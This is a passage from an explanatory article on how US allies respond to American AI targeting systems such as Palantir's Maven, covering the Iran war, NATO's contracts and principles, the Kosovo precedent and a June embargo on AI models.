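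The administration is also promoting exports of the American "AI stack" (chips, models and applications) to allies, and plans to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. The think tank Brookings argues that the embargo undermined this effort by branding allies as adversaries.

Some governments had already begun to look for other suppliers. According to Al Jazeera, German media reported in April that the country's armed forces would not give contracts to Palantir, because of concerns about a private company's access to national data systems. That decision covers only Germany's own systems, so German officers posted to NATO's headquarters may still work with Palantir's Maven.

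### Allies and the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February gave allies a specific reason to object to AI targeting. It is unclear whether any ally restricted access to its bases or data, or limited its participation, for that reason. A refusal alone would not show this, because a government could have refused because it doubted that the war was legal or feared Iranian retaliation. A host government would also have needed to know which strikes relied on AI targeting to object to it in particular.

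In one public dispute over participation, Al Jazeera reports, Trump warned European governments that he would end arms deliveries to Ukraine if they did not help to open the Strait of Hormuz again after Iran had effectively closed it. The threat suggests that some allies were reluctant to help, but not that their reluctance was related to AI.

Allied officials and politicians drew lessons from the way the Americans fought. Japan's defence ministry concluded that its forces had to keep pace with American decisions, which would tie Japan more closely to the American way of fighting. French senators used the school strike to illustrate the danger of bad data, but they were warning their own government rather than setting a condition for Washington.

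### Whether allies can change American systems

Shared systems could also give allies some influence over the United States. A company that sells to NATO, Britain and the Pentagon has a reason to build one product that satisfies its strictest customer. If NATO asked for a version of Maven that records the sources behind every proposed target, American officers could use the same function. Allies also provide bases, radar coverage and intelligence that Washington wants, and they can attach conditions to their use.

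NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo offers a precedent from before military AI. Allied governments objected to some of the targets American planners proposed, and France held up several in Belgrade. But the United States flew some missions, including those of its stealth bombers, on a separate national schedule, so allies could influence what NATO attacked without controlling everything the Americans did.

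The United States accepted the Principles of Responsible Use in NATO's 2025 plan for rapid adoption. This was a small concession, because those principles resemble the Pentagon's own and set no minimum time for approving a strike.

Allied pressure may not be the reason the June embargo ended. G7 leaders had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to advanced models, and the restrictions were gone within weeks. However, Anthropic had also agreed to cooperate with the US government on an AI protocol, according to DW, and American customers had lost the models too. The allies had asked for access to American AI, not for stricter limits on its military use.

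None of these cases shows an ally changing how an American system proposes targets or how officers approve them. NATO is well placed to try, because it has its own contract for Maven. It could ask for a launch to be cancelled if an officer does not answer in time, although an alliance-wide rule would need American consent. A single government could impose that rule on its own batteries without waiting for the others.
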